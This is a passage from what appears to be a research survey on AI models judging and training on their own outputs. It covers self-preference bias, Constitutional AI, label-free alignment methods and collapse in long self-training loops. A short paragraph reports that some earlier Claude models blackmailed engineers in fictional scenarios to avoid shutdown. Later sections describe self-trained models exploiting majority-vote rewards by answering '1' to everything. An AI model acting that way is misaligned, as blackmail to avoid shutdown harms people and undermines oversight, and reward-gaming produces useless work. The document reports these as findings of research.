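These values show how unusual a model's score for its own captions is, but not how many extra points it gives them. With twelve judges, the value cannot exceed about 3.3, so InternVL's is close to the maximum. If the other judges agree closely about a model's captions, even a small bonus from the model can produce a large value. An extreme score from another judge can make the value small. With the reference captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest value, 0.49, partly because LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions an exceptionally low score. Without LLaVA-1.5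 among the judges, Qwen's value was 0.93.

In one case, DeepSeek-VL2 wrote a caption that called a bow a blowgun, then scored it 0.940, well above its average of 0.819. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their own averages. Koyama and colleagues present this as self-preference, but the model may have misread the picture in the same way both times. To test this, another model could write a caption with the same mistake. If DeepSeek-VL2 scored that caption just as highly, the cause would be its misreading of the picture rather than a preference for its own wording.

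The researchers suggest that a model also favours its own text because it tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. Earlier work shows that judges give higher scores to text they rate as probable. Calibrated Self-Rewarding, described above, builds this tendency into its reward, because part of each sentence's score is the model's own probability for that sentence.

Some related models favoured each other too. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to two later LLaVA models, which reused parts of its training data or components. The four models built on Qwen language models gave one another's captions higher scores than expected in nine of twelve cases. Using a closely related model as the judge, instead of the model itself, may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

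### When a program can check the verdict

The caption experiment uses other models' scores to control for quality, so a judge that notices a real strength in its own captions can look biased. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using text tasks with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as passed. For judge $J$, they compare this error rate $O$ on its own answers with the average rate on answers from the set $S$ of unrelated models:

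$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{mean}_{G \in S}\, O(J,G)}$$

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 10% in other models' answers, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5.

On instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios were mostly between 1.0 and 1.5, and many were too uncertain to distinguish from 1. On programming tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The errors in its own programs might have been harder to notice, so the researchers sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 at three of the four difficulty levels. The result was less clear for another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, whose ratio was 6 overall but only 1.1 for the programs that were hardest to judge.

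Detailed criteria therefore do not prevent self-preference, but they did reduce it compared with asking a judge to choose between two answers, perhaps because a direct comparison makes it easier for the judge to recognise its own. Scoring each answer as a whole reduced self-preference about as much as using separate criteria.

Other studies of text differ on how common the bias is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. In *Play Favorites* (2025), some models still overrated themselves after a correction for quality, but Llama 3 8B underrated itself.

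*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, so GPT-4 was not unusual in preferring its own. After a correction for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general taste for model-written text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a bias of five points, but it might have missed one of two or three.

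### Self-preference in generated images

There is less evidence for images, but it suggests that judges don't favour pictures made by their own developer's models. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) tested this directly with pictures to which models had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. GPT-4o accepted OpenAI's pictures about as often as the average judge did. It accepted 92.5% of the fog pictures, compared with an average of 91.6%, and 85.0% of the snow pictures, compared with 85.8%. Gemini scored Google's pictures lower than the average judge did.

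The averages in *VIF-Bench* (2026) show no favouritism either. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 a score of 7.55 out of 10 and Google's Nano Banana Pro 7.13. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 7.65 and 6.80, a wider lead for OpenAI's model than OpenAI's own judge gave it. No human scores accompany these figures, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

Both experiments tested whether judges favour pictures from their own company. A unified model that judges its own pictures is more closely connected to them, particularly if it uses the same weights to generate and interpret images. In a direct test, models such as BAGEL, Show-o and Janus-Pro would score one another's pictures, and people would rate the same pictures.

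The caption results are a poor guide to whether BAGEL favours its own pictures. A preference for probable wording can raise a caption's score but not a picture's. BAGEL also uses largely separate weights for reading and drawing pictures. It could still overlook its own mistakes if both sets of weights learned the same wrong association, such as that a microwave always has a visible door.

### Groups of judges

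Combining several judges can cancel preferences that they do not share. Koyama and colleagues built a group from GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2, with a weight for each model's score. The table compares each member's score for its own captions with the group's score for those captions, on the same scale as before:

| Captions by | Scored by the model itself | Scored by the group |
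| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The group removed most of the bias, although it underrated LLaVA-OneVision. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone on one set of captions (56.4 for the group and 56.1 for GPT-4o, on a scale up to 100) and slightly less well on another (59.0 and 61.5). The method also needs human labels, and Koyama and colleagues used 26,382 captions that people had rated to set the weights.

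Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference in judging text but did not remove it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families.

Using several judges does not correct a mistake that they all make. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with choosing the best of 16 pictures as ways of improving generated pictures. In two checks, people found the chosen pictures worse than those from reinforcement learning by 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A judge from a different model family put the differences at only 3.8 and 0.8 points, because, like the original judge, it passed many of the faulty pictures among those chosen. A judge four times the size of the original also passed many of them.

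Agreement between judges can even select for errors. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter judge choose among generated pictures for 300 prompts about different cultures. It did barely better than chance, and reordering the pictures changed its choice on 60% of the prompts. The choices that stayed the same after reordering were much better than chance, but keeping only the choices that a weaker second judge agreed with preserved the wrong ones. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, which had almost no position bias, the reordering test mostly discarded good choices.

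If a group of models judges the outputs and most of the verdicts come from outside models, the generator is no longer learning mainly from self-feedback. Its developers must also run several models to score every output.

### When self-preference affects a loop

In many loops, every output that the judge compares comes from the same model, so a general bonus for its own work is as harmless as any other bias that raises all the scores equally. Suppose that the score $s_i$ of output $i$ consists of its real quality $q_i$, a bonus $b$ that the model gives to everything it produces, and an error $h_i$ that differs from one output to the next. After subtracting the group's average, one gets

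$$s_i - \bar{s} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (h_i - \bar{h})$$

The bonus $b$ cancels out when a model compares two of its own captions, but its errors in judging them can still decide the result. For example, suppose a correct caption mentions a bow and a wrong one mentions a blowgun. Their real qualities are 0.8 and 0.4, and both get a bonus of 0.1. If the model misreads the picture and overrates the wrong caption by a further 0.5, that caption wins by 1.0 to 0.9, and DPO trains the model to write "blowgun". Without the bonus, the wrong caption would still win, by 0.9 to 0.8.

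A preference for probable wording can do the same kind of damage, because the loop would then favour the model's more typical outputs even when unusual ones were better.

The general bonus does matter when a loop uses a fixed cutoff. UniCorn, for example, kept a group of pictures only if at least one scored 7 out of 10, so a generous judge would let more poor groups through. The bonus also matters if the judge compares the model's outputs with human-written ones or another model's, or if developers use the same judge to compare the trained model with a competitor.

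Koyama and colleagues' measure averages over all of a model's captions, so it mainly captures the general bonus. If a loop compares a model's outputs only with each other, its developers need to know how often the judge agrees with people about two outputs from that model. Ahn and colleagues did a small check of this kind when they compared their video judges with human annotators.

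## What can replace the first human labels

Ahn and colleagues needed only 100 questions to check a judge against people, but preparing a judge usually takes more. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used 3,200 instruction examples and 1,630 judging examples. Researchers have tried to replace most of these labels with written principles, a small seed set that the model extends by itself, or deliberate errors generated by the model.

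### Written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic tried to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harmfulness. The researchers started from a model that had learned from human preferences about helpfulness alone, and so would help with almost anything.

The first stage was critique and revision. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a written instruction to list the ways its answer was harmful or illegal, and another to rewrite the answer. In the new version, the model advised against the idea. The researchers repeated this process four times for each prompt, each time picking one of 16 principles at random. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

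The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. For the largest models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. A model can apparently improve an answer without first judging it accurately.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that had only been pretrained, chose between them according to a principle from another set of 16. One principle favored the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers used the feedback model's probabilities for the two answers as labels, scaled to sum to 1. If it gave answer A 0.6 and answer B 0.2, the label for A was 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. This worked much better than rounding every label to 0 or 1, just as DreamLLM learned more from the probability of "yes" than from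 counted answers. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

The 182,831 comparisons made this way helped train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Each principle covered more than 11,000 comparisons on average. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of its data. They also wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The second-stage judge was a separate model, so this was self-feedback only in a loose sense.

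Crowdworkers then talked with different assistants and compared their answers. They found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. But the test put the older assistant at a disadvantage. Its labels came from a period when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive refusals. Anthropic had since changed its goal, and the crowdworkers in this test had instructions to prefer answers that explained the objection. This is a practical reason to use principles, because when the goal changes, rewriting a few sentences takes much less work than collecting new labels.

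Somebody still has to notice when the principles need rewriting. After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage such reactions, which seemed to help. They write that they want to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it entirely.

### How Anthropic uses principles now

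Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of this method since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced Claude's constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, and announced the change in *Claude's New Constitution*. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. The model that ranks the responses may therefore be an earlier version of the one that learns from the rankings. The announcement gives no figure for how much of the training depends on these rankings.

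People still make some of the judgements. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that post-training aims at the values in the constitution, and that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for explaining the principles. Some earlier models, including Claude 4, had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and the researchers looked for training that would prevent this. According to Anthropic's summary, training on prompts very similar to the test reduced the blackmail but did not improve results on a broader assessment kept out of training. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve alignment, although they looked nothing like the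 tests. Here the model learns directly from text about the principles, rather than the principles being used to grade answers.

### Spreading a small seed

A small initial set of labels can convey preferences that nobody has put into words. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with a version of the text model Mistral-7B that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. They trained it with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They then ran three more rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the model wrote two answers to every prompt, chose the better one, and trained on the resulting pairs.

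Kim and colleagues compare the two answers by computing a reward for each, rather than by asking the model to write a verdict. They use the reward formula behind DPO, which is $\beta$ times the rise in an answer's log-probability since a reference version of the model, here the version from before the model saw any preference labels. Suppose the log-probability of a clear answer has risen from −50 to −46, and that of a vague one from −40 to −39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the clear answer has a reward of 0.4 and the vague one 0.1. The clear answer ranks higher even though the model is still far more likely to write the vague one.

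Subtracting the old log-probability therefore removes much of the model's general preference for probable wording and keeps what the labels changed. In one test of the second round, this reward raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.6% to 15.1%. The win rate rose only to 12.8% when the reward was the latest model's probability alone, and to 13.6% when an outside reward model, PairRM, chose the answers.

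The final model did better than Zephyr, which started from the same base model and instruction data but learned from all of UltraFeedback's labels:

| Training | Labels used | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning only | None | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on the seed | 3.3% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Seed and three rounds of self-judging | 3.3% | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Zephyr | 100% | 10.0% | 11.8% |

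Much of the lead over Zephyr comes from longer answers, since it shrinks from 11 points to less than 4 after correcting for length. On MT-Bench the two models were almost level, at 6.94 and 6.87 out of 10. Zephyr also learned from a fixed set of answers, while the other model kept writing new ones. New answers alone were not enough, however. The length-controlled win rate was 11.9% when PairRM chose the better answers throughout the loop, and 9.3% when the model was prompted to choose them itself.

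Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the seed. The table gives length-controlled win rates after two rounds of self-judging:

| Labelled pairs in the seed | DPO on the seed | After two rounds | Gain from the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 500 | 7.85% | 10.36% | 2.51 |
| About 1,000 | 7.68% | 12.36% | 4.68 |
| 2,000 | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.20 |
| About 6,000 | 11.37% | 18.52% | 7.15 |

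A larger seed made the loop more effective, up to 2,000 pairs. Tripling the seed from there improved the model's starting point but did not increase the gain from the loop. The particular examples also matter, as final results ranged from 13.8% to 16.4% across three random draws of 2,000 pairs.

Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4. A GPT-4 model also judges the comparisons in AlpacaEval. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of labels from one model can be very effective when a closely related model does the final grading. Labels from people, who disagree with each other more, might not work as well.

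### Starting from a base model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid depending on a model that had already learned from preferences. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, they turned the base model LLaMA-65B into an assistant called Dromedary with fewer than 300 lines of human text, including 195 prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples.

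LLaMA first wrote many new requests in the style of the human prompts. It then answered them using the principles and examples it had been given, noting before each answer which principles applied. In one of the worked examples, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The notes list the principles on candour and dated knowledge, because the model's knowledge ends in 2021, and the answer explains this limitation. The researchers then removed the principles and notes and fine-tuned LLaMA on the answers alone, so that it would answer this way without the instructions. Finally, they trained it to write in more detail.

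Dromedary never scores or compares its answers, so this is not strictly self-feedback. The principles influence each answer as the model writes it, and no later step filters out bad answers. Sun and colleagues found that Dromedary sometimes broke its own principles by inventing information. With GPT-4 as the judge, it did better than OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 and worse than ChatGPT. The researchers had not yet tested which of the 16 principles mattered or asked people to evaluate the assistant.

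### Errors made on purpose

If a model deliberately makes a good answer worse, nobody has to label which version is better. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* to train a model that judges text about images. They started with Meta's 11-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and about 100,000 images with questions from an existing collection.

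For captions and other long answers, the model writes two responses and then changes one or two details in one of them, such as a number or a colour. It is instructed to keep the length, structure and style the same, so that the judge has to look at the image to find the error. The unaltered response is labelled as the better one. This label can be wrong if the model has already made a mistake. If it writes "three cats" in both responses about a picture of two, and then changes the number to "two" in one, the response with the wrong number will be labelled as better.

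Changing a detail works less well for a short answer to a multiple-choice or mathematics question, because the error may be too obvious. The model therefore answers each of these questions 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer counts as the better one, and a randomly picked different answer counts as the worse one.

Next, the model judges each pair of answers in both orders and explains its reasoning. The researchers keep a verdict only if it matches the expected one both times. They fine-tune the model on these verdicts and their reasoning, and the improved judge starts the next round. The share of data that passed rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. A judge that guessed at random would pass about 25% of the time, so the initial model may often have chosen an answer by its position.

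The filter cannot separate correct judgments made for good reasons from lucky guesses. In one published case, the judge correctly preferred a response that copied a number from an image accurately over one that added a zero. But the reason it gave was that the response described the font and layout, and it never mentioned the zero.

Lin and colleagues tested the judge on two benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark for generated pictures described earlier. Scores are the share of correct choices:

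| Test | Starting model | After four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 0.383 | 0.538 |
| General instructions | 0.297 | 0.503 |
| Invented details | 0.304 | 0.514 |
| Reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| Questions about images | 0.565 | 0.689 |
| Safety | 0.317 | 0.329 |

According to the paper's abstract, the judge's overall score on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.38 to 0.51, a slightly smaller rise than in the results by round. By either measure, the trained judge was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) and a Llama model eight times its size (0.539), but behind GPT-4o (0.624). On Multimodal RewardBench, all three larger models were well ahead of it. Both benchmarks consist of pairs, so guessing should score about 0.5, and the large gain on VL-RewardBench took the judge from worse than guessing to slightly better.

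Surprisingly, the judge did worse on reasoning and on questions about images when the researchers built the pairs for short-answer questions using the collection's answer key instead of the most common answer. This was partly because the majority method produced more usable training data, and its advantage shrank when the researchers gave both methods the same amount. They suspect that using the answer key also let through more verdicts with poor reasoning.

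### Voting on image quality

Voting can also supply labels for qualities that have no correct answer. *Self-Evolving Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment via Voting and Ranking* (Wen, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoQuality, a method that used voting to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate the quality of photographs. The model compares each pair of pictures 32 times, in varying order, and the majority vote determines which is better. The researchers collected votes on 20,000 pairs per round.

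The model then learns to give single pictures scores from 1 to 5 that agree with the votes. Suppose picture A won the vote against picture B. Leaving out a small constant, the reward for a score $q_A$ is

$$\sqrt{\Phi\left(\frac{q_A - \bar{q}_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)}$$

where $\bar{q}_B$ is the average of the model's 32 scores for B, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of its scores for the two pictures, and $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If B averages 3.2 and the square root of the summed variances is 0.6, a score of 3.8 for A earns a reward of 0.92 and a score of 2.6 earns 0.40. GRPO makes scores like the first more likely.

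Wen and colleagues ran one round on ordinary photographs and another on copies with added blur, noise and other distortions. They knew how strongly they had distorted each copy but relied only on the votes. Across eight collections of rated images, the average correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.615 to 0.751 after the first round and 0.770 after the second. In a variant where the model learned from its own average scores instead of comparisons, the correlation reached only 0.738 and then stopped improving.

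Human ratings still gave better results on the kind of images they covered. On the collection that supplied the training photographs, EvoQuality reached a correlation of 0.835, while the best model trained on that collection's human ratings reached 0.953. On the other seven collections, EvoQuality scored 0.762 overall, and the best of the models trained on human ratings scored 0.704. EvoQuality lost that lead when the other models learned from three rated collections instead of one. The best result on unfamiliar collections came from applying EvoQuality to a model already trained on human ratings, which raised its correlation from 0.722 to 0.768.

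Majority voting amplifies the model's existing tendency. If a model picks the better of two pictures 60% of the time, the majority of 32 votes will be right about 84% of the time. If it picks the better one only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 84% of the time. Voting works only if the model is right more often than wrong on most pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to meet this condition for blur and noise, but it did no better than chance when Hu and colleagues had it choose between generated pictures.

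### What "no human annotation" leaves out

The phrase usually refers to one kind of label at one stage of training. Human judgements may have reached the model earlier, or through another model:

| Method | What people supplied | Earlier or indirect human input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI | 32 principles, examples, 42,496 prompts and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | A starting model trained on human preferences |
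| Spread Preference Annotation | Prompts from an existing collection | 2,000 labels from GPT-4, which had learned from human preferences |
| Dromedary | 195 prompts, 16 principles and 5 examples | Pretraining text |
| *Self-Improving VLM Judges* | Instructions for altering answers, and a collection of images and questions | A starting model tuned on human preferences |
| EvoQuality | Two instructions and a collection of photographs | A starting model tuned on instructions and preferences |

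Lin and colleagues write "without human annotations" in their title and, more narrowly, "without any human preference annotations" in their abstract. They collected no preference labels themselves, but they started from a model that Meta had already tuned with human preferences. The model's ability to recognise the better of two answers may have come partly from that tuning, and the loop may have made this ability more reliable without creating it. Running the same loop on the untuned base model would help to separate the effects of the tuning and the loop.

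Kim and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran their loop without a seed, using the base version of Mistral-7B as the reference and its instruction-tuned version as the current model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%, far less than with a seed. Since the reward measures the difference between the two models, it reflected only what instruction tuning had changed. The loop therefore still relied on human input from that earlier stage.

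Pretraining alone can give a model some ability to judge answers. Bai and colleagues compared pretrained models with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Each model had to pick the better answer in 438 conversations that the researchers had written or ranked, many of them about subtle harms. Larger pretrained models did better, and they came close to the preference models when they wrote out their reasoning. A pretrained model also supplied most of the harmlessness verdicts in the main experiment, although human-written examples showed it how to compare answers. Its knowledge of what people consider harmful presumably came from human text, so this approach needs fewer human labels but still depends on human judgement.

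People also decide when to stop training. Lin and colleagues stopped when scores on the two benchmarks levelled off, and both benchmarks contain human judgements. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human comparisons just to evaluate their models.

### Facts, taste and harm

Factual errors are the easiest to make on purpose. A model needs little knowledge to change "two cats" to "three cats", and the judge has to count the cats to find the error. This is consistent with the large gain in spotting invented details in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Principles help less with facts, because telling a model to be accurate does not give it the missing knowledge. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Dromedary scored 74% for honesty, only slightly above LLaMA's 72%.

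Principles can, however, make a model more likely to answer that it doesn't know. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 57% for LLaMA to 72% for Dromedary. But the share that was both truthful and informative rose only from 53% to 61%, so almost half of the gain came from truthful but uninformative answers.

Taste is harder to supply without examples of what people like. Lin and colleagues told their model to preserve an answer's style when altering it, so the resulting pairs contain little information about which style is better. Their judge improved greatly on the general-preference part of VL-RewardBench but barely changed on the corresponding part of Multimodal RewardBench (0.590 before and 0.591 after), which they attribute to a wider variety of images. EvoQuality did well without labels, but on a narrow kind of taste.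 People largely agree that a blurred photograph is worse than a sharp one, but much less about which of two sharp photographs is more beautiful. For preferences that people share less, starting with a small set of human labels looks more promising, though the experiment by Kim and colleagues tested only text and used GPT-4's preferences.

Principles have worked best at reducing harm. Dromedary's 16 principles raised the harmlessness score to 91%, from 71% for LLaMA, but barely changed honesty. Deliberate errors hardly changed the safety score in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. They point out that their model never produced toxic or biased answers for the training pairs, so the judge was not trained to reject them. Producing such answers on purpose might help, but it would require its own safeguards.

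The safety score also shows how useful a few human labels can be. At 0.33, the judge chose the worse answer about twice as often as the better one, unless many of its verdicts were unusable. Song and colleagues pointed out that a developer who knows that a judge favours wrong answers can reverse its verdicts. A hundred labelled pairs would be enough to notice a bias this large, whereas a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge would have made it stronger.

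## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds

Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap almost vanishes within two or three rounds, but a loop can keep running after that. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran one for more than a thousand training steps to test whether a model could keep improving on mathematics problems with only its own feedback.

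### Training on agreement

Their judge is a majority vote. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to a problem. The most common final answer counts as correct, and solutions that reach it get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these rewards, with the usual penalty for drift. The votes come from the current model, so the labels change as it learns.

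The researchers trained on three collections of problems and compared each run with one that used the correct answers. On MATH-12K, voting worked about as well as using the correct answers. On past AIME competition problems, it worked as well or better over ten passes through the data. At first, training also made the votes more accurate.

On DAPO, a harder set of problems, the self-trained model again kept up with the model trained on correct answers at first. After about 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy collapsed, while the other model kept improving. By step 1,200, the self-trained model answered every problem with the number 1, alongside stray words such as "espionage". A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH-12K.

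### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model answers ten questions ten times each. On six of them, six answers are right. On the other four, five answers contain the same mistake and only two are right. The table shows what the vote rewards:

| The model's behaviour | Answers that match the majority | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 56% | 44% |
| Always gives its original majority answer | 100% | 60% |
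| Answers "1" to everything | 100% | Near 0% |

Moving from the first row to the second is a real improvement, although the model has lost the right answers to four questions. The model in the third row earns the same reward as the one in the second. It earns more on new, difficult questions, because a model that tries to solve them will sometimes give different answers to the same question. Once all the answers to a question agree, they get the same reward, so the votes no longer push the model towards any answer, including the right one.

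*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The model may still be able to solve the problem. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts ended in 0, so they all got full reward.

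Wrong votes do not always ruin a run, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that their effect depends on whether the errors in a batch of training examples have a shared component. If the model makes unrelated mistakes on four problems, their effects on the weights may largely cancel out, but the effects add up if every mistake makes "1" a more likely answer.

### Ways to delay the collapse

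Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training before accuracy fell, using correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems to decide when. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to find a good stopping point.

Another was to take all the votes from the starting model and keep them fixed. Always answering "1" then earns nothing unless the starting model's majority answer was 1. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with changing votes. But a fixed vote preserves the starting model's mistakes, such as those on the four questions in the example.

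The researchers also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either with the answer key or, without labels, by how consistently the model gave the same answer. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy about matched that of training with correct answers on all of DAPO. However, the model was soon giving the same answer about 90% of the time, which left it little to learn from, and the researchers say a longer run could still collapse.

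Later experiments also found ways to keep such loops stable for longer:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer a rephrased version of each question as a cross-check. The votes stayed accurate on three models whose ordinary majority votes became much less accurate.
- *M-GRPO* (2025) anchors training to a slowly changing copy of the model, and avoided the collapse on three sizes of Qwen3.
- *Two is better than one* (2026) combines two kinds of self-generated reward with a limit on drift. It kept pace with training on correct answers for 340 steps.

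None of these results shows that a loop can run indefinitely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards that models can compute themselves and varied four training settings, including the strength of the penalty for drift. Performance rose and then fell in nearly every case. The settings affected when performance collapsed, but even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps.

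### Noisy verdicts in smaller models

A loop with preference pairs can also deteriorate, but for a different reason. DPO requires one answer to be marked as better even when two are equally good, so a weak judge labels many near-ties arbitrarily. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 3,400 human-written examples, each model ranked its own answers with the DPO-based reward that Kim and colleagues used.

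Their remedy compares two generations of the judge. The current model and the previous round's model both rank five answers to each prompt, which gives ten pairs. If they order eight of the ten the same way, the consistency $C$ is 0.8. The researchers average $C$ over all prompts and train with

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term swaps the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the preferred answer being better. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing that probability towards 1.

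The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests of science, everyday reasoning and mathematics:

| Rounds of self-feedback | Plain loop | CREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The problem with the plain loop appeared only after the first round. With CREAM, the model stopped improving after three rounds and then declined only slightly.

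The weaker Llama-2 got worse much sooner. Its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds of the plain loop, but rose to 50.5% with CREAM. It reached 59.4% when an outside reward model, helped by the tests' training labels, ranked the answers. CREAM therefore prevented the decline, but it could not make up for Llama-2's weakness at judging answers.

Consistent judgments are also not always accurate. In the plain loop with Llama-3, the first two judges ordered only 39% of pairs the same way, fewer than expected by chance. CREAM raised this to 73%, and to 92% a round later, but its judges still ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly. If two generations make the same mistake, they will agree, and CREAM will treat the wrong label as reliable. Because $C$ is an average, it weakens good and bad labels in a round equally.

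### When the rejected answers improve too

Even accurate verdicts become less useful if the answers grow too similar, as they did in the four rounds that Wang, Wang and colleagues ran. The researchers prove an upper limit on the difference between the two answers' gradients, which drives a DPO update:

$$\lVert \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l) \rVert \le K\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, and $K$ is a constant for that pair. As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero.

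To keep the preferred and rejected answers from becoming too similar, the researchers have the original model and the current one each write seven answers to every prompt. The current model scores all 14. Its own best answer becomes the preferred one, and the worst of the 14, often from the original model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. If one of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it becomes the new preferred answer. The researchers then discard the temporary model and train the current one on the improved pairs.

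Each round requires two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of this method with four of the plain loop:

| Method | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loop, four rounds | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Rejected answers from the original model, four rounds | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Full method, two rounds | 29.4% | 27.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. They may also make judging easier, since a trained model's best answer is usually clearly better than an untrained model's worst. On Llama 3.1 70B, however, the full method raised the win rate only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

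The plain loop was still improving in its fourth round, so the shrinking gap had slowed it without causing a collapse. The remedy does not correct the judge's errors. Both the plain loop and the remedy worked better when an outside judge, AutoJ-13B, scored the answers, and the researchers say the remedy would not work at all if the plain loop failed completely.

### Longer loops with images

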